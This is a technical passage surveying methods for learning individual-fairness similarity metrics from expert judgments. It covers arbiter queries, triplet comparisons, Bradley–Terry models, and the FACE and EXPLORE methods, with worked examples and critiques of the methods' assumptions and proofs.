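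The arbiter's rejections provide information that a record of fair decisions lacks. Suppose all the true distances are 0 or 1 and obey the triangle inequality. People then fall into clusters, with distance 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Suppose also that the arbiter accepts exactly the classifiers that are fair under this metric. If no accepted classifier separates Ben from Chloe, they must belong to the same cluster. Otherwise, the classifier that approves only Ben's cluster would be fair, and the arbiter would have accepted it. The complete set T is therefore enough to identify a metric of this kind.

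To get finer distances, Dwork and colleagues suggest using several arbiters with different thresholds. Each arbiter treats a pair as being at distance 1 if their true distance is above its threshold, and at distance 0 otherwise. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, only the first arbiter counts a pair at true distance 0.40 as far apart, which places the distance between 0.25 and 0.5. Rounding down, here to 0.25, gives a submetric.

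This suggestion has a problem when decisions are yes/no. Suppose A and B are 0.2 apart, B and C are 0.2 apart, and A and C are 0.4 apart. The arbiter with the 0.25 threshold rejects any classifier that separates A from B or B from C. Any classifier that separates A from C must also separate B from one of them, so the arbiter rejects it too. The observer then wrongly concludes that A and C are within 0.25 of each other. The estimate is still a submetric, but if chains of small steps link the whole population, it assigns distance 0 to every pair.

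### Arbiters who are only roughly right

A human expert might accept a slightly unfair classifier. Dwork and colleagues model this with a weak oracle, which accepts every classifier that a strong oracle would accept and rejects any classifier that is far from all of those. Its answers on the remaining classifiers can be arbitrary. What the observer can recover depends on how the definition measures "far".

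One measure is the Hamming distance, the number of people for whom two classifiers make different decisions. The weak oracle then accepts only classifiers that differ from some member of T on at most δ people. Dwork and colleagues state that exhaustive search still works if any two members of T differ on more than 4δ people. Two accepted classifiers near the same member then differ on at most 2δ people, while two near different members differ on more than 2δ. The observer can therefore sort the accepted classifiers into groups, one for each member of T, and pick any classifier from a group knowing that it is wrong about at most δ people.

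If δ is 5, any two fair classifiers must differ in their decisions on more than 20 people. If the metric groups people into clusters, reversing the decision for one whole cluster turns one fair classifier into another. Every cluster must then have more than 20 members, so the method doesn't work when a person has only a few true equals.

The Hamming version also assumes that the arbiter has a good idea of who should get a "yes", but an expert may know only which people should be treated alike. The paper then uses a transportation cost, which is the share of all pairs that a fair classifier t treats alike and a candidate classifier splits. For example, if t approves A and B and refuses C and D, it treats two of the six possible pairs alike, A with B and C with D.

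| Candidate approves | Pairs it splits that t treats alike | Transportation cost | Hamming distance from t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (t itself) | None | 0 | 0 |
| C, D (the reverse of t) | None | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone | None | 0 | 2 |
| A | A–B | 1/6 | 1 |
| A, C | A–B, C–D | 2/6 | 2 |

The reverse of t makes the opposite decision about everybody, but it has zero cost because A and B still get the same outcome as each other, and so do C and D. An observer who knows only that the arbiter's answers are correct up to this cost can't tell which of the two classifiers is fair. The observer can recover only the partition, with A and B on one side and C and D on the other. This doesn't matter for learning a similarity metric, because the fairness inequality also ignores which side gets which decision.

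Approving everyone also incurs no penalty, because it splits no pairs. But the penalty is not symmetric. If approving everyone were the fair classifier and the candidate approved only A and B, the candidate would split four of the six pairs. Dwork and colleagues also consider a symmetric version, which counts the pairs that one classifier treats alike and the other splits, and describe it as easier to handle.

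### Sharp Extraction

The paper's main theorem is about Sharp Extraction, a procedure that queries a weak oracle of the transportation-cost kind. The tolerance δ is now a fraction of pairs. For each fair partition it finds, the procedure returns two groups of people, one entirely within each side of the partition, and leaves only a few people out of both groups.

The bound on how many comes from counting pairs. If a side holds a share τ of the population, separating a share x from the rest of that side splits about 2x(τ − x) of all pairs. The tolerance limits this to δ, so x is at most

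(τ − √(τ² − 2δ)) / 2.

If 1,000 people are split evenly and the tolerance is 0.5% of pairs, the procedure leaves out at most 5 of the 500 people on each side.

The procedure first asks the judge about every classifier. Of those the judge accepts as fair, it discards any that approve or refuse almost everybody. It then groups classifiers that nearly agree with, or nearly reverse, one another, and splits each group into two sets so that the classifiers within a set nearly agree. Within each set, it merges classifiers in pairs, and a merged classifier approves anyone whom either of the two approves. The procedure keeps a classifier only if its merger with every other member of its set is also in the set. Merging all the remaining classifiers gives one that refuses only people on the same side of the fair partition, and a mirror-image step does the same for the other side.

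Dwork and colleagues leave the proof to a longer paper, and one step seems to need more than their definition of a weak oracle provides. Suppose the arbiter accepts the fair classifier t and another that differs only in approving Ben instead of Ana. The merged classifier, which approves both, is within the tolerance, but a weak oracle may reject it, and the procedure would then discard t. The step works for an arbiter who accepts every classifier within the tolerance.

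The theorem also assumes a good deal about the fair classifiers. With the same tolerance of 0.5%, the requirements are:

- Every fair classifier, apart from those that treat everyone alike, approves more than 20% of people and refuses more than 20%.
- Any two fair classifiers that are not each other's reverse divide people into four groups (approved by both, by neither, or by only one of the two). At most one of these groups is empty, and each of the others has more than 20% of the population.
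- If a classifier is fair but its reverse is not, the arbiter also rejects everything close to the reverse. Here "close" allows up to 5% of the population to be misplaced in each direction.

Dwork and colleagues don't know whether the second requirement can be relaxed. The first requirement is already restrictive for a metric with clusters. A classifier that approves only one cluster is fair, so every cluster must contain more than 20% of the population, and there can be at most four clusters. To allow ten clusters, the tolerance would have to be below one pair in 800.

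### Is there a metric behind every judgment of fairness?

Dwork and colleagues present their results as evidence for the conjecture that a metric is "always at the heart of fairness", but they do not prove it. The evidence is weak because any yes/no classifier, fair or not, induces a coarse metric. A stronger test is whether one metric can explain all of an arbiter's decisions.

Some arbiters' standards cannot be expressed as a metric. Suppose A and B belong to one group, C and D belong to another, and the arbiter's standard is demographic parity. The arbiter accepts any classifier that approves one person from each group, everyone, or no one. For every pair of people, one of these classifiers separates them, so a metric that permits all of them must put every pair at distance 1. But that metric also permits approving A and B while refusing C and D, which the arbiter rejects. A similar problem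 arises with an arbiter who accepts a classifier but rejects its reverse, since no metric can distinguish the two. The observer can still list the partitions these arbiters accept, but a single metric that permits all of them will also permit classifiers the arbiter rejects.

Counterfactual fairness fits the conjecture better. If the true causal model is known and people's features determine their background factors, a yes/no classifier is counterfactually fair exactly when it gives counterfactual twins the same decision. An arbiter who applies this standard is using a metric that puts twins at distance 0, perhaps without realising it.

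The extraction procedures work on any arbiter, fair or not. If an expert accepts a classifier that refuses all women, the induced metric puts every woman at distance 1 from every man. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only as good as the expert, which leaves open whether anyone could be the expert they imagine. They also apply their argument to interpretability, the goal of making classifiers understandable to people. If an interpretable classifier is one that a knowledgeable person can recognise as fair or unfair, that person's verdicts contain information about a metric, and an observer can in principle extract it.

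### Reducing the number of questions

Without further assumptions, choosing questions more cleverly can't avoid the need for exponentially many. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a learner trying to find one hidden string of n zeros and ones by testing one string at a time. In the worst case this takes 2^n − 1 questions, because each "no" rules out only the string just tested. A classifier for n people is such a string, so the same bound applies to an arbiter who accepts only one classifier.

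Even knowing that the arbiter uses a metric does not help much. Suppose 40 people form exactly two clusters. A rejected classifier rules out only one of about 550 billion ways of dividing them. If the arbiter would instead say whether two given people are at distance 0, the observer could find the clusters in 39 questions by comparing one person with each of the others.

Dwork and colleagues left efficient extraction to future research. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) shows that questions about whole classifiers can be efficient when the judge's standard has a simple form. The judge says which of two classifiers is better, and this preference is assumed to depend only on each group's error rates, through a weighted formula that penalises errors and differences between groups. The learner finds the weights by repeatedly narrowing the range in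 which each could lie, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But the result measures group fairness. The judge has no preference between two classifiers with the same error rates in every group, even if they approve different individuals, so the answers don't show who is similar to whom.

Research on similarity metrics has moved to asking about a few people at a time. Pragya Sur, who co-wrote *Abstracting Fairness*, later worked with Olson and colleagues on learning a metric from triplet queries. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks whether two people are similar and how large a gap between their scores is acceptable.

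## Can the metric be learned by asking who is more similar to whom?

A triplet query asks whether person A is more similar to B or to C. Answering one is a much smaller task than judging a classifier for a whole population, and probably easier than stating a distance. Ilvento argues that few people are used to expressing similarity as a number, and that each new number may be harder to give than the last because it must be consistent with all the earlier ones. Triplet answers don't give the size of any distance, so Ilvento adds a few exact distances. Olson and colleagues use only triplets, and get the missing information from an assumption about how often the arbiter makes mistakes.

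### Measuring everyone from one person

In the basic version of Ilvento's method, the arbiter answers every question correctly. The observer picks one person, r, as the representative and then takes three steps.

1. Sort everyone by distance from r. The question "is r more similar to x or to y?" puts x and y in order. The observer inserts people into a sorted list one at a time, comparing each newcomer with the person in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half that remains, and so on.
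2. Attach numbers to the list. The arbiter gives the exact distances from r to the first and last people on it. If these differ by no more than a chosen tolerance α, the observer assigns the smaller one to everybody on the list. Otherwise, the observer cuts the list in half and repeats the step on each half.
3. Take differences. The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their numbers.

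Suppose eight people are at distances 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.11, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.38 from r, and α is 0.1. The first and last distances differ by 0.36, which is more than α, so the observer cuts the list in half and asks about the fourth and fifth people. The first half spans 0.09 and the second 0.07, both less than α, so the first four people are assigned the distance 0.02 and the last four 0.31. The observer needed four exact distances for eight people.

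By the triangle inequality, the exact difference |d*(r, x) − d*(r, y)| never exceeds d*(x, y). Rounding can increase the difference by at most α, so the result is an α-submetric. In the example, the fourth and fifth people's distances from r differ by 0.20, but their numbers differ by 0.29.

If the arbiter's distances don't obey the triangle inequality, the method's error can be much larger than α. In an earlier example, B and C were 0.8 apart and A was 0.3 from each. With B as the representative, the estimated distance between A and C is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but the arbiter would put it at 0.3.

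For N people, Ilvento's bounds are O(N log N) triplets and O(max(1/α, log N)) exact distances, where O means "up to a constant multiple". Sorting 1,000 people takes at most about 9,000 triplets. The proof of the second bound treats α as fixed, so the formula gives too low a number when α is small. If people's distances from r fall into ten separate clumps, the observer has to find the edges of each clump by repeated halving. With 1,000 people and an α of 0.1, this can take around 100 exact distances. The formula gives a small multiple of 10, and asking about everyone directly would take 999.

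### How many representatives?

A single representative r can't distinguish two people equally far from r, so the observer repeats the procedure with other representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Ilvento shows that, before rounding, the estimate from r falls short of the true distance between x and y by at most twice the distance from r to the nearer of the two. The estimate for a pair is therefore close to the true distance if at least one of the two people is close to some representative.

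Representatives drawn at random will be close to many people if the population is tightly packed. Suppose that a share a of people each have at least a share b of the population within a small distance γ of them. Ilvento proves that

(1/b) ln(1/(bδ))

random representatives are enough to put every one of those people within 3γ of a representative, with probability at least 1 − δ. Any pair that includes one of them then loses at most 6γ of its distance. For b = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 25 × ln 500, or about 155 representatives.

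Unlike this number, the number of triplets depends on the size of the population. Sorting 1,000 people around each of 155 representatives takes up to 1.4 million triplets, or nearly 3,900 hours of work at ten seconds per answer. Ilvento reduces the number of exact distances needed by adding quad queries, in which the observer judges whether A and B are closer together than X and Y. The observer can then merge the 155 sorted lists into one and attach numbers to all of them at once, but the merging takes about another million comparisons.

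How much of the metric 155 representatives preserve depends on the population. Ilvento illustrates the definitions with points in a unit square, where 31% of the points have at least 4% of the others within γ = 0.1. The theorem guarantees that a pair keeps half its distance only if the pair is more than 12γ apart, which is 1.2 here. The square's diagonal is only 1.41, so the guarantee covers very few pairs.

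The guarantees are stronger for a more tightly clustered population. If 90% of people had 4% of the population within 0.02 of them, and 80% of pairs were more than 0.24 apart, the same 155 representatives would preserve at least half the distance for 79% of pairs. Ilvento calls the guarantees conservative and says they are meant to show what is possible. Knowing the form of the metric would also help a great deal. If the true distance is straight-line distance in a plane, exact distances from three representatives who are not in a line determine everyone's position.

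### People the arbiter has never seen

A lender also needs distances for next year's applicants. Ilvento extends the method to them by assuming that threshold functions are learnable. A threshold function indicates whether a newcomer is within distance t of a representative r. The assumption is that, for every representative and each of a fixed set of thresholds, an efficient algorithm can learn this function to any desired accuracy from labelled examples drawn from any population.

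The rules are learned from examples in the sorted and numbered lists. For each representative, a vote among these rules places the newcomer's distance between two thresholds, and the observer uses the lower one. As before, the method then takes the difference between two individuals' numbers for each representative and uses the largest difference as its estimate. With high probability, the resulting metric overstates the distance by α or more for at most a small share ε of pairs, where α is now the widest gap between neighbouring thresholds.

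The assumption doesn't restrict the form of the metric, which makes the method very general, but it requires the learning algorithm to be extremely accurate. With 155 representatives and ten thresholds there are 1,550 rules, and an error in any of them can spoil an estimate. To keep ε at 5%, the proof allows each rule to be wrong about at most one person in 62,000. No algorithm could reach that accuracy if the arbiter's judgments depended heavily on something missing from the recorded features. Ilvento regards such a failure as useful information, because if arbiters agree with one another but no algorithm can predict their answers, people may have to keep making the decisions themselves.

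Even when the method works as intended, the submetric can contradict the arbiter. Suppose A and C are both 0.2 from the only representative but 0.4 from each other, while B is 0.4 from the representative and 0.2 from A. The arbiter says that A is more similar to B than to C. The submetric reverses this, because it gives a distance of 0 between A and C and 0.2 between A and B. Every predictor that is fair under the submetric is also fair under d*, but people may object to the results. Ilvento's example is a tax that treats the richest and the poorest alike and the middle class differently.

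She also considers an arbiter who can't make very fine distinctions. This arbiter may answer "too close to call" when two distances are nearly equal, and may give slightly wrong numbers, as long as the errors stay below a known limit. The method still works, but with a larger overall error and fewer exact distances. The arbiter must still get every clear comparison right.

### What comparisons leave open

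Exact distances are the hardest labels to collect, so it would be convenient to do without them. *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries* (Kumar and Dasgupta, 2024) shows that for a fixed group of N people, with no assumed formula for the distance, N² log N error-free triplets are enough to determine the answer to every possible triplet query. For 1,000 people, that is about 10 million triplets.

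These comparisons don't determine the distances. Replacing each distance with its square root changes none of the answers and preserves the triangle inequality, but turns a distance of 0.04 into 0.20. Even learning who is more similar to whom requires an arbiter who distinguishes ties from real differences. If the arbiter only ever says that B is "at least as close" to A as C is, the metric that puts every pair at distance 1 fits every answer.

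Assuming a Mahalanobis distance removes most of this freedom. For a metric on monthly income and monthly rent, the observer asks the arbiter whether an applicant is more similar to someone whose rent is $1,000 higher or to someone whose income is $500 higher, then adjusts the income gap until the arbiter finds the two equally similar. If the income gap is then $1,000, income and rent count equally, so k₁₁ = k₂₂. Similar questions about someone whose income and rent are both higher give k₁₂ relative to k₁₁ and k₂₂.

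Kumar and Dasgupta prove that about p(p + 1)/2 such searches recover the matrix for p features to any chosen accuracy, up to a scaling factor. For 20 features, an error of 0.1, and a matrix that gives the most important combination of features ten times the weight of the least important, their bound is about 4,100 triplets. That is very few, but the questions are about invented people with precisely chosen features. The bound also becomes infinite if some combination of features has zero weight.

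No number of error-free triplets can determine the scaling factor, because doubling every distance leaves every comparison the same. The scale matters for fairness because doubling the distances lets a lender double the gaps between people's chances of getting a loan.

One exact distance would be enough to set the scale. If the arbiter says that two people are 0.2 apart and the unscaled metric puts them at 0.5, every distance should be multiplied by 0.4. A fair decision also helps, even though it gives only a minimum distance. If a fair lender gave those two people chances that differed by 0.1, the correct multiplier is at least 0.2. Using exactly 0.2 gives a submetric for the whole population. Fair decisions can therefore provide a safe scale for a metric learned from triplets.

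### Learning from an arbiter who makes mistakes

Olson and colleagues drop the requirement of perfect answers. They assume that the arbiter follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons from the 1950s. When the arbiter considers whether person i is more similar to j or to k, the probability of answering "k" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))).

If j and k are equally far from i, the arbiter is equally likely to answer "j" or "k". If the squared distance to j is larger by 1, the arbiter correctly answers "k" 73% of the time, and if it is larger by 3, 95% of the time.

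They also assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K has low rank, which means that only a few weighted combinations of the features affect the distance. With 20 features, K has 210 unknowns in general but only 57 if its rank is 3. Ilvento gives a reason to expect something like this. Someone comparing college applicants can't keep every grade and essay in mind, and probably judges them on a few general qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

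A matrix of rank r can be written as K = WWᵀ, where W has one row per feature and r columns. The method looks for the W that makes the arbiter's actual answers most probable. It minimises a loss, the average over all the triplets of

log(1 + exp(−y(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))),

where y is 1 if the arbiter answered "k" and −1 if the arbiter answered "j". Gradient descent does this by repeatedly changing W a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

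The loss isn't convex in W, so gradient descent may progress slowly or converge to a poor solution. Olson and colleagues show that the loss is well behaved close to the true W, apart from rotations of W that leave K unchanged. They therefore need a starting point close to the true W, which they construct as follows.

1. Set aside the tenth of people with the most extreme features, and centre the remaining features so that each averages zero.
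2. For each person i, treat the answers as a tournament in which j beats k if the arbiter judged j to be farther from i. An existing algorithm, Rank Centrality, simulates a random walk among the contestants that tends to move from losers to winners. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of time that the walk spends at j is proportional to exp(d(i, j)²).
3. Take logarithms. This gives each person's squared distance from i, plus an unknown constant that is the same for everyone in i's tournament.
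4. Put the results for all the tournaments in a square table and subtract the row and column averages, which removes the constants. After multiplication by −½, the table shows how people's positions relate to one another under the metric.
5. Find the r combinations of features that best account for the table. This is an eigenvector problem, which computers solve easily, and the solution is the starting W.

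The calculation in the last two steps is called spectral because it uses eigenvectors and eigenvalues. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, a 2017 paper whose notation Olson and colleagues borrow, had already studied noisy triplets and low-rank matrices. Olson and colleagues say it analysed the best-fitting matrix, whereas they analyse a procedure for finding one.

### How close the estimate gets

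The main theorem bounds the difference between the estimated matrix K̂ and the true one, K*. After T steps of gradient descent with data on n people,

‖K̂ − K*‖ ≤ C(e^(−T) + 1/n)

for some constant C. The first term is the error from stopping early. It shrinks by a constant factor with each step, although the proof doesn't show that this factor is exactly e. The second term is the error from limited data. Doubling the number of people halves it, but the observer collects a fixed share of all possible triplets, so the number of questions grows about eightfold.

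The theorem assumes that people are drawn independently from a population with few extreme values, and that the distances between them vary enough for comparisons to be informative. The constant C is unspecified and depends on the size of K*, so the theorem gives no figure for the error with, say, 120 people. The proof also seems incomplete at one step. It bounds the error of the starting point by a multiple of √(log n / n), then uses the smaller √(1/(n log n)) without explaining the improvement. The analysis of gradient descent relies on the smaller bound.

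An error in K̂ can also make distances either too large or too small, whereas Ilvento's method errs mostly on the safe side. Suppose ‖K̂ − K*‖ is 0.01 and the straight-line distance between two people's features is 2. Their squared distance can then be wrong by 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Two people who should be at distance 0 could appear √0.04 = 0.2 apart, so even a small error in the matrix can matter for the pairs that the fairness requirement protects most.

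Olson and colleagues tested recovery in simulations with 120 people, 20 features and a true matrix of rank 3. They included each of the 120 × 119 × 118 = 1,685,040 ordered triplets with probability ½, so each run used about 840,000 simulated answers, or nearly 15,000 for each of the 57 unknowns. A human arbiter who took ten seconds per answer would need about 2,300 hours.

Some of the people were artificial, and others came from real records, including a US census survey, credit-card customers in Taiwan and a US health survey. Olson and colleagues generated a random matrix for each dataset and drew the answers from the Bradley–Terry model, so the metric and the answers were artificial even when the people were real. In every setting shown, 200 steps of gradient descent brought the estimate close to the true matrix. The simulations therefore support the algorithm when its assumptions hold,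 but they don't show how it would perform with a different pattern of mistakes or with many fewer answers. The researchers also trained classifiers on the estimated metrics to see whether fairness under those metrics carried over to the true ones.

### Getting the scale from mistakes

Error-free triplets can't determine the scale of a Mahalanobis distance. Olson and colleagues recover the scale from how often the arbiter is wrong, without asking for any exact distances. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an arbiter who is right 73% of the time must be comparing squared distances that differ by 1. If every distance were twice as large, the squared distances would differ by 4 and the arbiter would be right 98% of the time.

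This works only if real arbiters make mistakes at exactly the assumed rate. A more careful arbiter with the same views about similarity would answer more consistently, and the method would estimate larger distances. If the arbiter never made a mistake, larger distances would always fit the answers better, so the estimate would grow without limit. Combining answers has a similar effect. If three independent arbiters are each right 73% of the time, their majority is right 82% of the time. Fitting the model to the majority answers would inflate the distances by more than a fifth, which is the unsafe direction.

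The scale the model recovers is also hard to reconcile with the one fairness uses. When outcomes are yes/no, a distance of 1 already permits any difference in treatment. If B is identical to A for the task and C is at distance 1 from A, then under the model an arbiter asked which of them is more similar to A would still choose C 27% of the time. Real arbiters would presumably do better, so fitting the model to their answers would give distances well above 1 for pairs like A and C. Those distances measure how easily an arbiter can tell people apart, and deciding how large a gap in people's chances is acceptable requires other information.

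Shah separates these two questions. Annotators first say whether two people are similar, and the model sets the probability of a "similar" label at 1/(1 + exp(−5(1 − d))). This choice of formula fixes the scale, so a pair at distance 1 is equally likely to get either label, and a pair at distance 0 gets "similar" 99% of the time. The acceptable gap in scores is then a separate judgment. The labels come from a majority vote in which ties count as "not similar", which pushes the estimated distance up.

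*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about mistakes, requiring only that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. It also allows metrics that are not linear in the original features, by computing a much longer, possibly infinite, list of features and learning a Mahalanobis distance on that list.

In return, they guarantee only that the learned metric predicts new triplet answers nearly as well as the best metric of the permitted kind, and its scale could still be wrong. They describe the number of triplets needed as growing with the square of the number of features in the ordinary linear case, but the constants are large. With 20 features, typical settings and 95% confidence, their inequality requires about 72 million triplets to bring the excess loss below 0.1, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a coin toss. The bound is conservative,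 and practical methods may need far fewer.

The table compares the assumptions of the three main approaches.

| | Distances from representatives | Error-free triplets | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Triplets and a few exact distances | Triplets about invented people | Triplets about a random sample |
| Arbiter's mistakes | None, or small and bounded | None | Random, at a rate set by the distances |
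| Form of the metric | Any that obeys the triangle inequality | Mahalanobis | Low-rank Mahalanobis |
| What fixes the scale | Exact distances | Nothing | The assumed rate of mistakes |
| What extends it to new people | Learnable threshold functions | The formula | The formula |
| Direction of error | Mostly too small | Either | Either |

### Arbiters who disagree

All three approaches assume a single arbiter, or several who share one metric. Tatli and Vinayak point out in *Metric Clustering From Triplet Comparisons* that people from different backgrounds can differ systematically in what they consider similar. Most methods still fit a single metric to everyone's answers.

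Suppose half the arbiters compare loan applicants only by income and the other half only by debt. A metric fitted to all the answers would give some weight to both income and debt, so it would match neither group's view. It would put two applicants with equal incomes and different debts some distance apart, although the first group considers them identical. If that group is right, the metric overstates the distance.

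Tatli and Vinayak use the triplet answers to sort the arbiters into groups, then learn a separate metric for each group. This requires enough answers from each arbiter to tell which group they belong to. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) studies a milder kind of disagreement, in which people share a metric but have different ideals. Each person prefers whichever of two items is closer to their own ideal. If each person makes far fewer comparisons than there are features, the observer generally can't learn anything about the shared metric from the answers, however many people take part. But if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, each person can help to recover one part of the metric, and the observer can put the parts together.

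Sorting the arbiters into groups doesn't show which group is right. Ilvento suggests resolving small disagreements by taking the smallest distance that any arbiter's answers imply for each pair. This is safe if at least one arbiter doesn't overstate the distance for that pair. For serious ones, she recommends discussion, because the arbiters may know different things about the people involved or society may have no settled view.

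Taking the smallest distance would not work for the arbiters who disagree about income and debt. Two applicants with the same income would be at distance 0, and so would two with the same debt. If for any two applicants there were a third with the income of one and the debt of the other, that third applicant would be at distance 0 from both, so the lender would have to give everyone the same chance of a loan.

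## Can the metric be learned from groups or pairs of comparable people?

Labels that mark people as comparable, meaning that they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, set a maximum distance between those people, which fair decisions cannot do. These labels can also take very little work to collect. An expert who puts 1,000 people into one comparable group labels 499,500 pairs at once.

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed two methods that use such labels. FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) takes groups of comparable examples, and EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) takes pairs that someone has marked as comparable or not. Both estimate the matrix of a Mahalanobis distance, usually on embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words, texts or people.

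### FACE

FACE assumes that each person's features φ have the form

φ = Au + Bv + noise,

where u stands for the person's irrelevant traits and v for the relevant ones. The observer sees only φ. The columns of A are the directions in which the features move when an irrelevant trait changes, and FACE estimates these directions in order to remove them:

1. In each group, subtract the group's average from every member's features. Members of a group have nearly the same relevant traits, so this almost cancels the term Bv.
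2. Pool the results from all the groups and find the k directions in which they vary most. This is a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation.
3. Set the matrix to I − P, where I leaves the features unchanged and P picks out their component along those k directions. The new distance is the ordinary straight-line distance with the k directions deleted.

Suppose a college records each applicant's test score and weeks of paid coaching, and a panel decides that whatever coaching adds to a score is irrelevant. The panel forms two comparable groups. One contains applicants with a score of 50 and no coaching, 54 and three weeks, and 58 and six weeks. The other contains applicants with 60 and one week, and 68 and seven weeks. Once FACE has subtracted the averages, everyone is at (−4, −3), (0, 0) or (4, 3). These points lie on one line, in the direction (0.8, 0.6). With that direction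 gone, the distance between two applicants is

|0.6a − 0.8b|,

where a is the difference in their scores and b the difference in their weeks of coaching. The applicant with 50 and no coaching is now at distance 0 from the one with 54 and three weeks. Somebody who scored 54 with no coaching is 2.4 from both. FACE has in effect deducted 4 points from the score for every three weeks of coaching.

The groups show which differences the metric should ignore, but not how much the other differences should count. FACE gives all the remaining directions equal weight, and someone must still choose a multiplier to convert a distance of 2.4 into a gap in probabilities.

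The observer also has to choose k. Deleting an extra direction can only shrink distances, so a k that is too large errs toward a stricter fairness requirement. If k is too small, some irrelevant differences still count.

### How accurate is FACE?

Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in the estimated matrix by the sum of two terms. One comes from having limited data, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparable pairs. The other is a bias that remains however much data the observer collects:

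b = 1 / (R − 1).

Among people labelled comparable, R is the smallest variance along any irrelevant direction divided by the largest variance that relevant traits and noise together produce in any direction. When R is 11, the bias is at most 0.1, and the distance between two people who differ only in irrelevant ways shrinks to at most a tenth of its original value. When R is 2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two matrices of this type never differ by more than 1.

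The theorem therefore requires groups whose members differ mostly in irrelevant ways. If the panel had grouped applicants who differed far more in ability than in coaching, FACE would have deleted a direction close to the test score. The remaining distance would have depended mainly on weeks of coaching, which is the opposite of what the panel wanted.

### EXPLORE

EXPLORE is designed for less tidy labels. It assumes that an annotator marks a pair as comparable with probability

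2 / (1 + exp(d)),

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two people. At d = 0 the annotator always says "comparable", at d = 1 the probability is 54%, and at d = 3 it is about 9%. The method finds the matrix that makes the actual labels most probable. This is a variant of logistic regression, and the function it maximises is concave, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a false peak. After each step, the algorithm replaces the matrix with the nearest positive semi-definite one.

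The error in the matrix again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. There is no bias term this time, because the model already allows comparable pairs to differ a little in relevant ways. The guarantee requires the features to be bounded and the labels to follow the assumed formula (the proof uses a slightly modified version). Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply uniform groups, since a large group carries more information than separate pairs. They recommend EXPLORE where annotators are less consistent.

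Unlike FACE, EXPLORE produces a scale, but it does so by assuming a rate of labelling, much as Olson and colleagues do with triplets. The scale also depends on which pairs the researcher collects. Suppose annotators would call half the pairs of a certain kind comparable, which corresponds to a squared distance of 1.10. If the researcher gathers incomparable pairs at twice the rate of comparable ones, only a third of such pairs in the data are labelled comparable. The estimated squared distance then rises to 1.61, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

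### The experiments of 2020

Mukherjee and colleagues first tested both methods on word embeddings, which are known to encode social stereotypes. For FACE, they used the embeddings of 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as a single comparable group. For EXPLORE, they sampled 50,000 pairs of those names, labelled comparable, and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word, labelled incomparable.

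They then ran ten standard association tests, which check whether one set of words is closer in meaning than another to a third set, such as pleasant words. Three of the tested associations are harmless, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and both methods preserved them. The other seven are stereotypes about race, sex or age. All seven were statistically significant in the original embeddings and stayed significant after two earlier methods of removing bias. EXPLORE left two significant, as did FACE with 50 directions deleted.

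An association may remain even when it is no longer statistically significant. After EXPLORE, the association between science and male terms was no longer significant (p = 0.06), but its effect size was still 0.65, down from 1.05. FACE also did not improve steadily as it deleted more directions. It removed four stereotypes with 3 directions, three with 10 and five with 50, and at 50 the association between young people's names and pleasant words was slightly stronger than in the original. Deleting directions never increases a distance, but these tests compare angles, which can grow or shrink.

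The other experiment used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a man and a woman as comparable if both were above that income or both below it, and any two people on opposite sides of it as incomparable. They fitted EXPLORE to these pairs and also deleted a direction that predicted gender. They then trained a classifier with SenSR, a method from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) that penalises the classifier when changes to a person's data that are small under the metric make its predictions worse.

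The classifier gave the same prediction for 98.7% of people when the researchers changed their recorded race and gender, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary classifier. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, was 79.4%, compared with 82.9%. But SenSR with a simpler, hand-built metric had already given the same prediction for 98.4% of people, with a balanced accuracy of 78.9%. Most of the gain in fairness therefore came from deleting obvious directions and training with SenSR, and learning the metric from pairs added little.

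### Who decides which people are comparable?

Both methods rely entirely on the people who form the groups or pairs to decide that coaching or gender is irrelevant, which is arguably a moral judgment. If the panel in the college example had grouped together applicants with equal coaching but different scores, the same algorithm would have deleted the score.

Taken literally, the income labels put every high-earning man at distance 0 from every high-earning woman. Any two high-earning men are then at distance 0 from the same woman, and so from each other. The labels therefore define only two clusters, high earners and low earners, which the matrix approximates as well as the features allow. If an employer underpaid a woman because of her sex, the labels mark her as not comparable to a man with the same skills and a fair salary.

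*Black Loans Matter* (2020) describes this method with race in place of gender and presents it as a way to satisfy lending regulations that concern groups. The choice of pairs builds a form of group fairness into the metric. If applicants who would repay are close together regardless of race, a fair predictor must give them similar chances of approval, so approval rates among creditworthy applicants will be similar across races.

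Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, suggest another rule for groups that judges find hard to compare, which is to rank each group separately and treat people at the same rank as equally deserving. For example, a programming-languages researcher in the top tenth of their field would match a machine-learning researcher in the top tenth of theirs, even if the machine-learning researcher has many more citations.

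The two rules can contradict each other. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than $50,000. A man who earns more than 80% of men is then above $50,000, but a woman who earns more than 80% of women may not be. In that case they are incomparable by income label but equal by rank within their sex. An algorithm cannot determine which rule is right, because each rule defines the labels that the algorithm would learn from.

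### What later work has done with these metrics

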